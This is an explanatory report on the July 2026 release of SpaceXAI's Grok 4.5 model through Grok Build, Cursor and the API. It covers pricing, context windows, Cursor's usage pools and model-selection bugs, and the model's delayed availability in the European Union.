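# Grok 4.5 in Grok Build, Cursor and the API, and its delayed release in the European Union

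## What are Grok 4.5, Grok Build, Cursor and the SpaceXAI console?

Grok 4.5 is a large language model, an AI system that generates text in reply to text. SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's space company SpaceX, released it on Wednesday 8 July 2026. SpaceXAI's launch notice, *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026), listed three ways to get the model: Grok Build, SpaceXAI's own coding tool; Cursor, a code editor whose maker SpaceX had agreed to buy; and the SpaceXAI console, a website where developers sign up to connect their own software to the model. The company added that Grok 4.5 was not yet available in its products or console in the European Union, and that it expected to release it there in mid-July.

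SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 on Wednesday 8 July, a day earlier than Musk had announced. In late June, Musk said the model had entered private beta testing at SpaceX and Tesla. Early on 8 July, he wrote on X, the social network that SpaceXAI owns, that the public would get the model on Thursday 9 July. PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026) reported that date the same morning, but SpaceXAI opened access later that day. Early coverage that gives 9 July as the release date reflects the original plan.

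### The model and the ways to reach it

Grok 4.5 is the model, and Grok Build, Cursor and the SpaceXAI console are ways to use it. A company can open, price or close each way of access separately in a given region.

A model is a very large set of numbers, fixed during training, plus the software that runs them. Grok 4.5 accepts text and images and produces text. It can open files or start programs only through a product built around it. Several products can use the same model, and each can offer more than one. SpaceXAI released Grok Build before Grok 4.5 and made the new model the default in Grok Build on launch day. Cursor kept offering its own older model, Composer 2.5, alongside Grok 4.5.

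Models work in tokens, pieces of text that are often only part of a word. Software cuts the user's text into tokens, and the model computes a likely next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats this until the reply is complete. Customers also pay by the token. *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks*, by Singh for Reuters, defines input tokens as the text, code or other data that a customer sends, and output tokens as what the model generates in response. For Grok 4.5, SpaceXAI charged $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. According to a listing on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, the input includes the conversation history as well as the latest question. A long exchange therefore costs more with every turn, since the earlier turns are sent again.

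A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once. SpaceXAI's developer documentation, *Grok 4.5*, lists the model's window as 500,000 tokens, or about 375,000 words of prose by the usual rule of thumb of three-quarters of an English word per token. Code usually takes more tokens than prose of the same length, so less of it fits. For programmers, the window limits how much of a codebase (the full collection of files that make up a program) the model can work with at once.

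### The API and the console

An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive answers without a chat window. SpaceXAI's launch notice included a complete example, a command of a few lines that anyone with an account could copy. The command contains a key that identifies the paying customer, the name of the model, and the text for the model to work on. The text in this example is a short function that should return the median of a list of numbers, with a request to find the bug and explain it.

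The API only returns an explanation, probably with a corrected function. The customer's own software has to use that answer, for example by showing it on a website or passing it to another program.

The SpaceXAI console is the website where developers create API keys and pay for use. Singh calls it the company's "developer portal". Requests to the model go through the API, so when SpaceXAI wrote that Grok 4.5 was available "from the SpaceXAI console", it meant that developers could now call the model through the API.

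### Coding agents: Grok Build and Cursor

A programmer who uses only the API to fix the median function has to send the code off, read the reply and correct the file by hand. A coding agent does this work instead. It is a program that runs the model in a loop. It first sends the model the user's task and a description of the available tools, such as reading a file, editing a file or running a command. The model can reply with a request to use one of these tools, written in a fixed format that the program recognises (SpaceXAI lists this ability among the model's features as "function calling"). The program carries out the request on the user's machine and sends the result back to the model, which then produces its next request. For the median function, the agent might open the file, change a line, run the tests, find that one still fails and change a second line, all before the user sees a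 finished answer.

The loop is also why agents use so many tokens. Every file the program opens and every error message from a failed test goes into the context window, and much of it goes in again on the next round.

Developers encounter the difference when they connect other software to Grok Build. TanStack, which publishes tools for web developers, offers connectors to many AI services, most of which send a request over the web and wait for the reply. TanStack's *Grok Build*, the documentation for this connector, warns that Grok Build "runs its own agent loop and executes its own tools". TanStack requires users to run it in a sandbox, such as a container on a server, which limits the files the agent can reach. Unlike a bad answer from an API, which has no effect until somebody acts on it, an agent's mistake may already have changed a file.

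Grok Build runs in a terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands. To prevent unwanted changes, users can start a complex task in plan mode, which blocks all edits until they approve a plan, according to xAI's product page, *Grok Build*. They can also comment on individual steps or rewrite the plan. Approved changes then appear as a "diff", a comparison of the old lines with the new. The Decoder's *x.AI plays catch-up with Grok Build, its first terminal-based coding agent* judged the tool a late entry that stays close to its rivals, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The article also mentions sub-agents that work in parallel on larger tasks, and a mode for use inside scripts.

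Cursor is a code editor with AI built in, and it dates from 2023. Its maker, legally named Anysphere, is usually called Cursor too. The company says early versions only suggested how the code might continue, and it now speaks of "AI teammates" that can take on whole jobs. Cursor therefore includes a coding agent, and it overlaps a good deal with Grok Build. In July 2026, the clearest differences were that programmers used Grok Build in a terminal and Cursor in an editor, and that the two products had different owners.

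### What SpaceXAI and Cursor built the model for

SpaceXAI presented Grok 4.5 as a model for "coding, agentic tasks, and knowledge work". Agentic tasks are multi-step jobs that a model carries out with tools, in a loop like the one above. Knowledge work here mostly means office work. The company's examples include Excel workbooks with formulas that run across several sheets, PowerPoint slides with diagrams made from the program's own shapes, and text in Word. Cursor's list is similar and adds data science, finance and legal work. In SpaceXAI's own benchmark results, Grok 4.5 scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on two of four coding tests and lower than Anthropic's stronger Fable on all four.

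These aims partly explain the choice of routes. Axios' *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5* noted that the company was pitching the model more as a tool for coding and agentic work than as a consumer chatbot, and all three routes in the launch notice reach people who write software.

SpaceXAI calls Grok 4.5 "SpaceXAI's smartest model", which it "trained alongside Cursor". Cursor's launch announcement, *Introducing Grok 4.5*, calls it "our most intelligent model" and says Cursor "trained [it] jointly with SpaceXAI". The two accounts assign credit slightly differently but don't really conflict on the facts. Cursor contributed trillions of tokens of data on how its users, and the agents working for them, deal with code and software tools. SpaceXAI ran the training in its Memphis data centres, on tens of thousands of Nvidia GB300 chips. Quartz described this as an exchange of data and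 compute (processing power).

Because Cursor helped train Grok 4.5, it counts the model among its own, which it did not do with earlier Grok models. Cursor's subscriptions include an allowance for its own models, separate from the allowance for models by outside companies such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Moon (2026), in *SpaceXAI Launches Grok 4.5, Its First Built With Cursor's Help*, identified the partnership as what was new about this release.

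### How the companies came together

SpaceXAI is the former xAI, the AI company that Musk ran separately from SpaceX until early 2026. *‘Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale’* (Condon and O'Brien, 2026) reported on 3 February that Musk was merging the two. xAI kept its name for several months after the merger. On 6 May Musk wrote that xAI would be "dissolved as a separate company" and become SpaceXAI, "the AI products from SpaceX" (quoted in Xinhua, *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company*, 2026). The company's X account announced the new name on 6 July (Gizmodo, 2026).

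That was two days before the launch of Grok 4.5, and it explains much of the inconsistency in the documents. SpaceXAI's own example request still uses the address api.x.ai and a label for the customer's key that begins with XAI. SpaceX itself did not change its name, although Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* (2026) states that it did.

On Tuesday 21 April 2026, Cursor and SpaceX announced a partnership that lets Cursor train its models on Colossus, xAI's supercomputer. Cursor wrote that it had wanted to push its training much further but had been "bottlenecked by compute". SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX partners with Cursor on AI training, floats potential $60B acquisition* (2026) reports that SpaceX could buy Cursor for $60 billion by the end of the year, and would pay $10 billion for the collaboration if it chose not to. Two days before the announcement, CNBC had reported that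 Cursor was in talks to raise $2 billion at a valuation above $50 billion, not far from SpaceX's purchase price.

SpaceX took up the option in June, within days of its stock market debut, and disclosed the decision in a regulatory filing on 16 June. Nusca (2026), in *SpaceX will officially acquire Cursor for $60 billion*, reported the next day that SpaceX would pay in stock. According to the filing, Cursor would become a wholly owned subsidiary when the deal closed, which SpaceX expected in the third quarter. WTOP (2026) attributed part of Cursor's appeal to what SpaceX had called its "distribution to expert software engineers". Many programmers already used Cursor, while SpaceXAI had few business customers at the time.

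### Had SpaceX bought Cursor by launch day?

Reports from July disagree on whether SpaceX had completed its acquisition of Cursor. Axios called Grok 4.5 the company's first release since going public and "acquiring the AI coding startup Cursor", and Washington Examiner's *SpaceX launches Grok 4.5 on same day OpenAI rolls out new model* has nearly the same sentence. Constellation Research wrote in one article both that SpaceX had "acquired" Cursor and that the deal had yet to close.

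SpaceX's purchase of Cursor had not closed when Grok 4.5 launched. On launch day, Peers described Cursor as SpaceXAI's "soon-to-be subsidiary" in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*. Almost four weeks later, on 4 August, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in its coverage of SpaceX's quarterly results that the company still expected to complete the purchase in the third quarter. A later filing showed that the deal took effect on 14 August 2026, according to Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026), and Cursor also confirmed the completion in a statement. Reporters who said the deal closed in July most likely mistook the signed agreement for the completed purchase.

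Cursor kept its name and blog after the change of owner, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*, and its legal entity is still Anysphere. The timing of the deal matters for the EU because SpaceXAI's launch note ruled out access there "in any SpaceXAI products or the API console", and on 8 July Cursor was still a separate company's product.

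## How was Grok 4.5 offered in Grok Build and through the API?

Grok 4.5 became the default model in Grok Build on 8 July 2026. SpaceXAI sold Grok Build mainly through monthly subscriptions and did not publish how much use each one included. It charged for API use by the token at published rates, so developers could estimate what a job would cost.

### What the default setting did

Grok Build uses its default model when the user has not named one. The model runs on a server, so users did not have to download a new model when SpaceXAI changed the default.

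Before Grok 4.5, Grok Build ran on grok-build-0.1, according to a 28 June copy of the company's developer documentation archived by Tech Dev Notes (2026). The switch raised the context window from 256,000 to 500,000 tokens, so the agent could keep more files and test results in context during a long job.

SpaceXAI did not withdraw the older model from the API. On 13 July it still charged $1 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens for grok-build-0.1, according to Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs release notes* (2026). That is half of Grok 4.5's input price and a third of its output price. But the company clearly wanted developers to move. On launch day it changed the documentation's references to grok-build-0.1 and Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5 and rewrote code samples on more than 40 pages, as Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs release notes (July 2025)* (2026) recorded. (The "2025" in that title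 is a slip.)

To change models during a session, the user types "/model" and a name. A line in a settings file, config.toml, changes the default permanently. Users can also choose models from other companies. xAI, as much of the documentation still called the company, promised support for "any custom model". To add one, the user enters its name, the address of the server that runs it and where Grok Build can find the key. Tech Jacks Solutions reported that Cursor's Composer 2.5 had been in Grok Build's own menu since 1 June.

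The launch notice and the launch-day documentation both name Grok 4.5 as the default model. However, the sample settings file in xAI's *Settings*, last updated on 30 July, sets "grok-build" as the default and uses Grok 4.5 only for web searches. It also gives Grok 4.5 a context window of 1 million tokens, twice the real figure. Most likely, somebody added Grok 4.5 to an old sample without checking the rest.

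Grok 4.5 was the default only briefly. On 12 August SpaceXAI replaced the Grok 4.5 documentation page with one for Grok 4.6, according to Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs*, and by September Grok 4.6 powered Grok Build. SpaceXAI continued to sell Grok 4.5 through the API.

### Subscriptions and free use

When Grok Build appeared in May, some coverage described it as a benefit of SuperGrok Heavy, xAI's $300-a-month plan. Times of AI reported that xAI then opened it to subscribers of SuperGrok, which costs $30 a month and covers the Grok products, and X Premium Plus, which costs $40 and also includes extras on the social network X. xAI called the program an "early beta" and said that all subscribers to these two plans could install it. These terms still applied in mid-July, so Grok 4.5 reached Grok Build without a new plan or a higher fee.

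xAI published no usage quotas for any of the plans during the beta, so it is hard to tell how much usage the fee bought. At Grok 4.5's basic API rates, $30 would pay for 15 million input tokens or 5 million output tokens, but a subscriber might have received much more than that, or less.

SpaceXAI also advertised free use of Grok 4.5 "for a limited time" in Grok Build and Cursor. Its launch notice did not set an end date or a token limit. Some free access remained in September, when a version of Engadget's *How to use SpaceXAI's Grok Build* warned that free users would run out of tokens fairly quickly and that paying subscribers had higher limits. *Grok 4.7*, an October page in the company's documentation, which by then used the name SpaceXSI, also mentions a free tier in Grok Build. It is unclear whether this tier grew out of the launch offer.

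Programmers who ran Grok Build unattended in scripts could sign in with an API key instead. They then paid by the token, like other API customers. In mid-July, new API accounts came with $25 of free credit, enough for a fair amount of testing at Grok 4.5's rates.

The subscription prices above applied until 12 October, when the company closed the SuperGrok plans to new customers and replaced them with The X Subscription, according to AI Toolbox's *Grok Pricing 2026*. Existing subscribers kept their price and features.

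### The code release of 15 July

A week after the launch, the company published Grok Build's source code, about 845,000 lines of Rust, on GitHub. SpaceXAI's *Grok Build is Now Open Source* (2026) lists the loop that assembles the context and carries out the model's requests, the tools for reading and editing files, the terminal display, and the system for adding extensions among the contents.

SpaceXAI chose the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code, including in commercial products, as long as they keep the copyright and licence notices. Under the project's rules, the company does not accept outside contributions. Its staff continue to work on a private copy and send updates to the public one.

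xAI released the code for Grok Build but not the weights of Grok 4.5. Anyone who downloaded the code could see exactly how Grok Build assembled a request to Grok 4.5, but could not run the model on their own machine. xAI had previously released an older model, Grok-1, openly on GitHub.

The released code let programmers use Grok Build without SpaceXAI. They could compile it, connect it to a model on their own computer and work without a subscription or usage cap. To use Grok 4.5, they still needed access from SpaceXAI or a company that resold it.

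The release came a day after an outcry over privacy. According to Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, users had found that running Grok Build in a folder could upload the entire folder to the company's cloud storage. One user reported that it had uploaded their SSH keys (used to log in to other computers) and a password database. The company disabled the feature, and Musk promised to delete everything it had collected. None of this restricted access to Grok Build. The company reset usage limits for all users and turned data retention off by default, according to the developer-tools company Appwrite.

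### From a console account to an answer

An API customer first opens an account in the SpaceXAI console and creates a key. Anyone with the key can run up charges on the account, so developers normally keep it out of their code. SpaceXAI's examples read it from a setting on the developer's computer.

The developer's software then sends its request, with "grok-4.5" as the model name. SpaceXAI accepts requests in two formats, Responses and Chat Completions, which OpenAI had introduced for its own models. One of SpaceXAI's examples uses OpenAI's software library with a different key and server address. A team whose product already ran on an OpenAI model could therefore try Grok 4.5 by changing a few lines of code.

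SpaceXSI's *Pricing*, last updated on 10 October, states that the models a customer can use with an API key may depend on location and account limits. A page in the console lists the models available to each team.

Grok 4.5 works through a problem in text before it answers, which AI companies call reasoning. Developers control how much it does this with a parameter called reasoning effort, which can be low, medium or high and is high by default. Vercel, a web-hosting company that resells the model, suggests low effort for simple tool calls where speed matters, medium for data analysis, and high for difficult engineering or mathematics. Developers could switch reasoning off in the older Grok 4.3, but they can't in Grok 4.5. Because SpaceXAI charges for reasoning tokens, even a trivial question costs somewhat more than the visible answer alone would.

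The model can use several tools during a request. With function calling, described earlier, the customer's own software carries out the action. SpaceXAI's servers handle web search, searches of posts on X and code execution, in which the model writes a short program and runs it in an isolated environment. SpaceXAI charges separately for these server-side tools. In October, web search and code execution each cost $5 per 1,000 calls, and X search cost $5 per 1,000 posts retrieved. How often the tools are used depends on the model's output, so the developer cannot know the exact bill in advance.

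Grok 4.5's 500,000-token context window was larger than Grok Build users had before, but half the size of the 1-million-token window API customers had with Grok 4.3. Cursor set a smaller limit in its own editor. According to SpaceXAI, by late August the rate limit for each Grok 4.5 customer was 150 requests per second and 50 million tokens per minute. That is enough to fill the context window 100 times a minute, so few customers can have reached it.

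### Cached, long and priority requests

At launch, SpaceXAI's basic rates were $2 for input and $6 for output. It charged less for text it had recently processed and more for very long requests.

The discount matters most for agents, which resend the earlier conversation on every round. The server can store the results of its earlier computation in a temporary cache and reuse them from the beginning of the text up to the first difference. For example, if a developer puts the current time at the top of every request, the server can't reuse the cached results for anything below it.

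Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) gave the launch-day price of cached input as $0.50 per million tokens, a quarter of the normal input price. LLM Reference listed the same price a day later. By late August, SpaceXAI had cut it to $0.30.

Rates double once a request's input reaches 200,000 tokens, and the higher rates apply to the whole request, not only to the part above the threshold. SpaceXAI spelled out this rule in its documentation on 14 July, according to Tech Dev Notes. Sending 190,000 new tokens costs $0.38, while sending 210,000 costs $0.84.

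| Input in one request | New input | Cached input, July | Cached input, October | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200,000 tokens | $2.00 | $0.50 | $0.30 | $6.00 |
| 200,000 tokens or more | $4.00 | $1.00 | $0.60 | $12.00 |

*Prices per million tokens.*

Customers can ask for priority processing, which uses the same model but moves their requests ahead of others in the queue. The service was documented before Grok 4.5 came out. In October it cost twice the standard rate for every type of token, and customers paid the extra only when the reply confirmed that they had received priority.

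SpaceXAI did not offer a cheaper, slower option for Grok 4.5. Its Batch API accepts large jobs that can wait, usually for up to 24 hours, and discounts some models, but according to its documentation of 14 July, it rejects requests for Grok 4.5. The company also replaced Grok 4.5 with Grok 4.3 in its batch examples.

### What a coding task cost

Suppose an agent needs 25 calls to fix a bug, with an average of 40,000 input tokens per call. That adds up to 1 million input tokens, even though the files may be small. Suppose also that 80% of the input comes from the cache and that the model produces 16,000 output tokens in total. SpaceXAI reported a similar average of 15,954 output tokens per task on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering problems.

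| | Tokens | Cost in July | Cost in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 200,000 | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| Cached input | 800,000 | $0.40 | $0.24 |
| Output | 16,000 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Total | 1,016,000 | $0.90 | $0.74 |

Every call stays far below 200,000 tokens, so the long-request rates do not apply. Web search and other server-side tools would incur additional fees.

The cache affects the cost of this task more than the price of output does. If the cache failed completely, the same task would cost about $2.10. Requests can miss the cache because SpaceXAI runs the model on many servers, and a request may reach one that has not processed the conversation. The company therefore strongly recommends that developers label every request in a conversation with the same prompt cache key, which sends them all to the same server. For long jobs, it also recommends context compaction, which shortens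 the earlier part of the conversation.

Real tasks can cost considerably more than 90 cents. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ran Grok 4.5 in Grok Build on its own coding tasks and found that it cost roughly $2.50 per task (its article gives both $2.49 and $2.59). The tasks used 1.9 million tokens on average, nearly twice as many as in the example. This explains only part of the difference, so the agent probably also had a smaller share of cached input, wrote more output or made some calls above the 200,000-token threshold. On the same tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $5.07 in Codex and Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $11.80 in Claude Code.

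### Other companies that sold access

Developers could also buy access to Grok 4.5 through OpenRouter, Vercel, Cloudflare, Snowflake and Databricks, according to SpaceXAI's launch-day documentation. SpaceXAI calls these companies "model gateways". A gateway gives its customers access to models from many AI companies through one account and one bill, which makes it easy to compare models or to switch when one fails. Customers' access also depends on the gateway's own rules about who can use which models.

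On 9 July the gateways OpenRouter and Vercel both listed Grok 4.5 at SpaceXAI's own rates of $2 and $6. Amazon's AWS also listed the model.

On 28 July, GitHub, which Microsoft owns, announced that it was adding Grok 4.5 to Copilot, its AI coding assistant, at SpaceXAI's list price and with a context window of up to 500,000 tokens (GitHub, 2026). It introduced the model gradually to subscribers to the Pro, Pro+, Max, Business and Enterprise plans. They could select it in editors such as Visual Studio Code, Xcode and those made by JetBrains, without installing Grok Build or opening the SpaceXAI console.

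GitHub left Grok 4.5 off by default for companies with a Business or Enterprise plan, so an administrator had to enable it in the Copilot settings before employees could choose it. Individuals on a Pro plan didn't need anyone's permission to use it.

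## How was Grok 4.5 offered in Cursor?

Cursor added Grok 4.5 to its existing subscriptions on 8 July 2026, except in the EU. Using it counted against subscribers' allowance for Cursor's own models, although a billing error on launch day charged some use to the allowance for outside models. Cursor's version had about half the context window of the version SpaceXAI sold through its API. Some users had trouble keeping Grok 4.5 switched off.

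### What Cursor announced

*Grok 4.5 is now available!*, a post on Cursor's user forum, listed the model as available in Cursor's desktop editor, web version, iOS app, command-line program and SDK, which lets developers run Cursor's agent from their own programs. Individual and team plans included the model, and handyai's *Model Drop* listed it as available on all plans.

Users could choose low, medium or high effort, with high as the default, as in the API. On the Start plan, which Cursor sells only in India, effort is fixed at medium, according to Cursor's documentation. Cursor also sold a faster variant, Grok 4.5 Fast, at $4 per million input tokens, twice the standard price, and $18 per million output tokens, three times the standard price.

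In its launch announcement, Cursor promised double usage for the first week, meaning that Grok 4.5 used up the allowance at half the normal rate. Staff gave 15 July as the last day, while a user noticed that the Mac app showed 14 July. Cursor then extended the offer to 22 July, according to a staff reply in *First-party models 'Percentage Pricing'*.

### How Cursor counted usage

Most of Cursor's paid plans had two monthly allowances, or pools. One covered Cursor's own models: Composer 2.5, Grok 4.5 and Auto, a setting that lets Cursor choose the model. The other covered models from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

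Cursor called the pool for its own models "Auto + Composer" until launch day, when it renamed the pool "First-party models", according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026). Two weeks later, Tech Dev Notes reported, Cursor renamed it "Cursor Models" and called the other pool "Other Models". On the forum, staff and users usually called the "Other Models" pool the API pool, although it was unrelated to SpaceXAI's API.

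Cursor draws on a different usage pool depending on which model the user picks. It multiplies the tokens in the request by that model's rates and subtracts the result from the pool. When the first-party pool runs out, Cursor uses any credit on the account and then charges for further use if the customer has turned on pay-as-you-go billing. Otherwise the customer has to upgrade or wait for the next month.

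The same work can therefore use up the pool at very different speeds. The last column below gives the charge for the bug fix from the previous section.

| Model in Cursor | New input | Cached input | Output | Bug fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | $0.50 | $0.20 | $2.50 | $0.30 |
| Grok 4.5 | $2.00 | $0.50 | $6.00 | $0.90 |
| Composer 2.5 Fast | $3.00 | $0.50 | $15.00 | $1.24 |
| Grok 4.5 Fast | $4.00 | $1.00 | $18.00 | $1.89 |

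*Prices per million tokens, from Cursor's *Models & Pricing* as of November 2026.*

Users who switched to standard Grok 4.5 from Composer 2.5 Fast, Cursor's default at launch, made the pool last longer, while those who switched from standard Composer used it up about three times as fast. In RebornGeek's thread *Is cursor grok 4.5 better than composer 2.5?*, one subscriber used Grok 4.5 to plan jobs and the cheaper Composer to implement them.

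Cursor did not publish the size of the first-party pool. Staff said in *Question about First-party models pool limits* that the pool was larger on Pro+ than on Pro, and largest on Ultra, but that the company did not officially disclose the differences. They said the allowance for outside models was around $20 on Pro.

Enterprise customers on token-based plans had no separate pools. Their usage of every model counted against a single spending commitment. They still saved a little with Grok 4.5, because Cursor exempted its own models from the Cursor Token Rate, a surcharge that teams and enterprises paid on outside models. The surcharge was $0.25 per million tokens in November.

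By then, Cursor sold new plans as part of The X Subscription. These plans have a single weekly usage pool for Cursor's own models, which customers share between Cursor and the Grok apps. The cheapest paid plan, at $8 a month, includes Grok 4.5 at medium effort. Outside models cost extra and require a plan of at least $30. Customers on the older plans kept their two monthly pools, according to Cursor's *Usage and limits*.

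### Which pool paid on launch day?

Cursor staff first told users in the main feedback thread, *Share your Thoughts on Grok 4.5!*, that the model used the "Auto + Composer limits". But one user's API usage rose from 21% to 22% while they were working with Grok 4.5. Another user had plenty of the Auto + Composer allowance left but still got a message that Cursor had switched them to Composer 2.5 "after reaching API limit". Staff then reversed their answer and said that users who selected Grok 4.5 were currently drawing on the API pool.

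One of the two answers probably described what Cursor intended, and the other what its billing system was doing. Johnny_Lee1 asked about the same problem in *Grok 4.5 pricing for subscription plans*. Staff replied that Grok 4.5 belonged to the first-party pool, and that Cursor had charged it to the API pool for "a brief period" that day but had since fixed the error.

Complaints continued the next day. One user reported charges to the API pool from about 2 a.m. GMT. On the afternoon of 9 July, a staff member tested the model again and wrote in Cursor's feedback thread that it "should now be pulling from the first-party model pool".

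Some later reports had other causes. One customer who still saw no first-party pool turned out to have an enterprise plan. Another found that Grok 4.5 had started GPT subagents, which used up the API pool. Under Cursor's current rules, a subagent that runs an outside model counts as outside usage, even if the user selected Grok.

In *Is Grok 4.5 included in the Free Auto tier?*, a subscriber on an old plan with free Auto use reported that requests marked "Free" had reduced their credit balance from $221 to $214. Staff explained that "Free" meant credits or promotions had covered the request, and later that the first-party pool must have run out. The user counted only $35.74 of included Grok and Composer use, which seemed low for a pool that staff called generous. GPT requests had also used credits, although the user had spent just $11.31 of a roughly $20 allowance on them. Still without a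 satisfactory explanation after several emails with Cursor's support team, the user decided to take a break from the product.

### The smaller context window

In *The wrong context window size of Cursor Grok 4.5*, Li_Chuyang reported the model's 256,000-token context window in Cursor as a bug because SpaceXAI advertised 500,000 tokens. Staff replied that it was working as intended. At the usual rule of thumb of 0.75 words per token, 256,000 tokens is about 192,000 words of prose.

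*Why does Grok 4.5 in Cursor only have a 256k context window?* has the fullest explanation from staff. They described "Cursor Grok 4.5" as a separate model with a different configuration and said it was not simply a trimmed version of the 500,000-token model. They did not say why Cursor chose 256,000 tokens.

Cost was probably part of the reason. Cursor lists one set of rates for Grok 4.5 up to its limit, while SpaceXAI doubles its API rates from 200,000 tokens. A request with 210,000 new input tokens therefore costs $0.42 in Cursor, half the API price. Cursor later offered a 500,000-token window with Grok 4.7, but charged twice the standard rates for requests above 256,000 tokens.

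Cursor also withheld one of its usual tools from Grok 4.5, a picker that lets users answer the agent's questions by clicking an option. The questions appeared in the chat instead, and users had to type their answers. Staff confirmed in Cursor's feedback thread that this was intentional.

### Why Cursor refused customers' own API keys

Cursor lets many customers enter an API key from another AI company and pay that company directly for its models, but this does not work for Grok 4.5. Staff explained in *Bad request error when using cursor models with openai api key enabled* that Cursor's own models run on Cursor's infrastructure, so customers can't use an OpenAI key to pay for them.

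The restriction also affected people who did not want to use their own key for Grok. If they had an OpenAI key switched on for other models, Cursor also attached it to their Grok 4.5 requests, then rejected the requests with the message "This model does not support custom API keys". Anthropic and Google keys did not cause this problem, because Cursor applied them only to Claude and Gemini models. Cursor used the OpenAI key more broadly because many other services accept requests in OpenAI's format.

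Staff suggested opening the OpenAI section under Models in Cursor's settings, turning off the key and any custom server address, and trying again. Users could leave the key saved and turn it back on later, or turn it on and off with the "Toggle OpenAI key" command. In August, staff suggested another workaround in *OpenAI API key breaks Composer model*. Users could leave the key on and select Auto, which did not send the key to Cursor's own models, but Auto might choose a model other than Grok. The user who reported the problem objected that Cursor still let people select a model that would fail.

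According to staff in *Use grok plan with cursor-cli*, customers could not use a SuperGrok subscription's allowance to pay for Cursor, even in Cursor's command-line program. Before The X Subscription, anyone who wanted paid plans for both Grok Build and Cursor had to buy two separate subscriptions.

### Complaints that Grok came back after users disabled it

In mid-July, a user turned Grok off in Cursor's settings, started a chat with Anthropic's Fable 5 and sent a request. Cursor switched Grok back on and used it instead. In *Grok re-enables itself after being disabled in Settings*, staff called this a bug. Cursor was steering new chats towards a recommended model, at that time Grok 4.5, and ignoring the user's settings. Staff had no real workaround at first, so users had to select their preferred model again in each new chat.

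ZakThompsonEchelon had a more serious objection in *Cursor IDE force enabling Grok 4.5 and setting as default model*, because their organisation had not approved Grok. Staff told them that a Cursor promotion had suggested Grok 4.5 for new chats, and that a bug had let it override users' choices. Cursor had by then withdrawn the promotion. The user updated, restarted and selected their preferred model again, as instructed, but Cursor still switched them to Grok.

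Another user, who had turned off every Musk product in the model list, wrote in Cursor's feedback thread that Grok had come back six times, each time after GPT-5.5 reached a usage limit. Others found that Cursor kept turning on the more expensive Fast variant. Staff treated this as a separate bug.

Around the end of July, staff announced that version 3.14.7 had fixed the main problem and that disabled models would now stay off. A user on that version replied that Grok stayed off in the settings, but Cursor still used it whenever they chose Auto. Staff later said only that recent updates "include improvements". In *Model selection switching to grok 4.5*, someone reported the old behaviour on version 3.15.19. Staff also pointed users to a setting that makes Cursor start new chats with the last model used, as described in *Stop switching my default model to grok*.

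These forum posts describe individual users' experiences and can't establish how common a problem was, since people whose software works have less reason to post. Still, the feedback thread includes users who were very happy with Grok 4.5. Staff confirmed the bug behind the central complaint. Some users suspected that Cursor was deliberately forcing Grok on them because of SpaceX's pending purchase of the company. Cursor said it had chosen to promote Grok, but it consistently described the override of users' settings as a mistake.

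### Which route suited which user

Cursor best suited programmers who already subscribed to it and could work within 256,000 tokens. They paid no new fee, kept their editor and could save the other pool for models such as Claude. Cursor's staff said its Privacy Mode, which keeps customers' data out of model training, covered Grok 4.5. The range of outside models became less certain after SpaceX acquired Cursor, because OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to stop supplying Cursor and proposed 12 November 2026 as the cut-off date.

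Grok Build suited people who preferred a terminal and needed the full 500,000-token window for a fixed monthly price. It also suited experienced programmers who wanted to change the agent.

The API was best for developers who were building their own products or wanted to check each charge against a published rate. Developers named the model in every request, so a promotion in an editor could not change which model they used. But a long job with poor caching could quickly cost more than a subscription.

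In July, Copilot was safer than Cursor for a company that had to keep its staff from using Grok until someone approved it, because GitHub left Grok off by default.

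## What was withheld in the EU, and what reasons were given?

SpaceXAI withheld Grok 4.5 from all of its own products and the API console in the EU, and expected to release it there in mid-July. Cursor also withheld it from EU customers. In its launch notice, SpaceXAI gave no reason for the delay. Cursor's staff said on the company's user forum that they had to meet notification requirements under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

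### What the two companies held back

SpaceXAI announced the exclusion in a two-sentence note near the end of its launch notice. The note covered Grok Build, so programmers in the EU could not use the launch offer of free Grok 4.5 access in that product, at least at first.

The exclusion applied to the model, not the tools. SpaceXAI did not say which model Grok Build would run for EU subscribers in the meantime, but it was probably grok-build-0.1, the previous default.

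For developers, SpaceXAI listed the "API console" as excluded, not the API itself. This is slightly ambiguous, because a developer who already had a key might not need the console to send a request. Chizhik (2026), in *Grok 4.5 in Cursor Cuts Token Costs, EU Blocked*, took the exclusion to cover the whole API. That is the more natural reading, since a block that let in every existing customer would have achieved little.

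SpaceXAI's note did not cover Cursor, which was still a separate company's product. Cursor announced its own EU exclusion in one line of its forum post about the release, promising the model there "in the coming weeks". German-speaking customers could easily have missed this. The German version of Cursor's product page, *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt*, describes the model as "available today" and offers double usage for the first week, with no note about the EU. Cursor may have removed such a note once access opened, as it later updated the forum post to say the model was available everywhere.

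Neither announcement mentioned gateways such as OpenRouter and Vercel. It is unclear whether EU customers could use Grok 4.5 through them while SpaceXAI's own console was closed to the EU.

### Did the block extend beyond the EU?

SpaceXAI and Cursor both wrote "EU" without defining it. Neither company's announcement mentioned Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, which are in the European Economic Area with the EU's 27 member states but are not in the EU. The announcements also didn't mention Switzerland or the United Kingdom, which are in neither.

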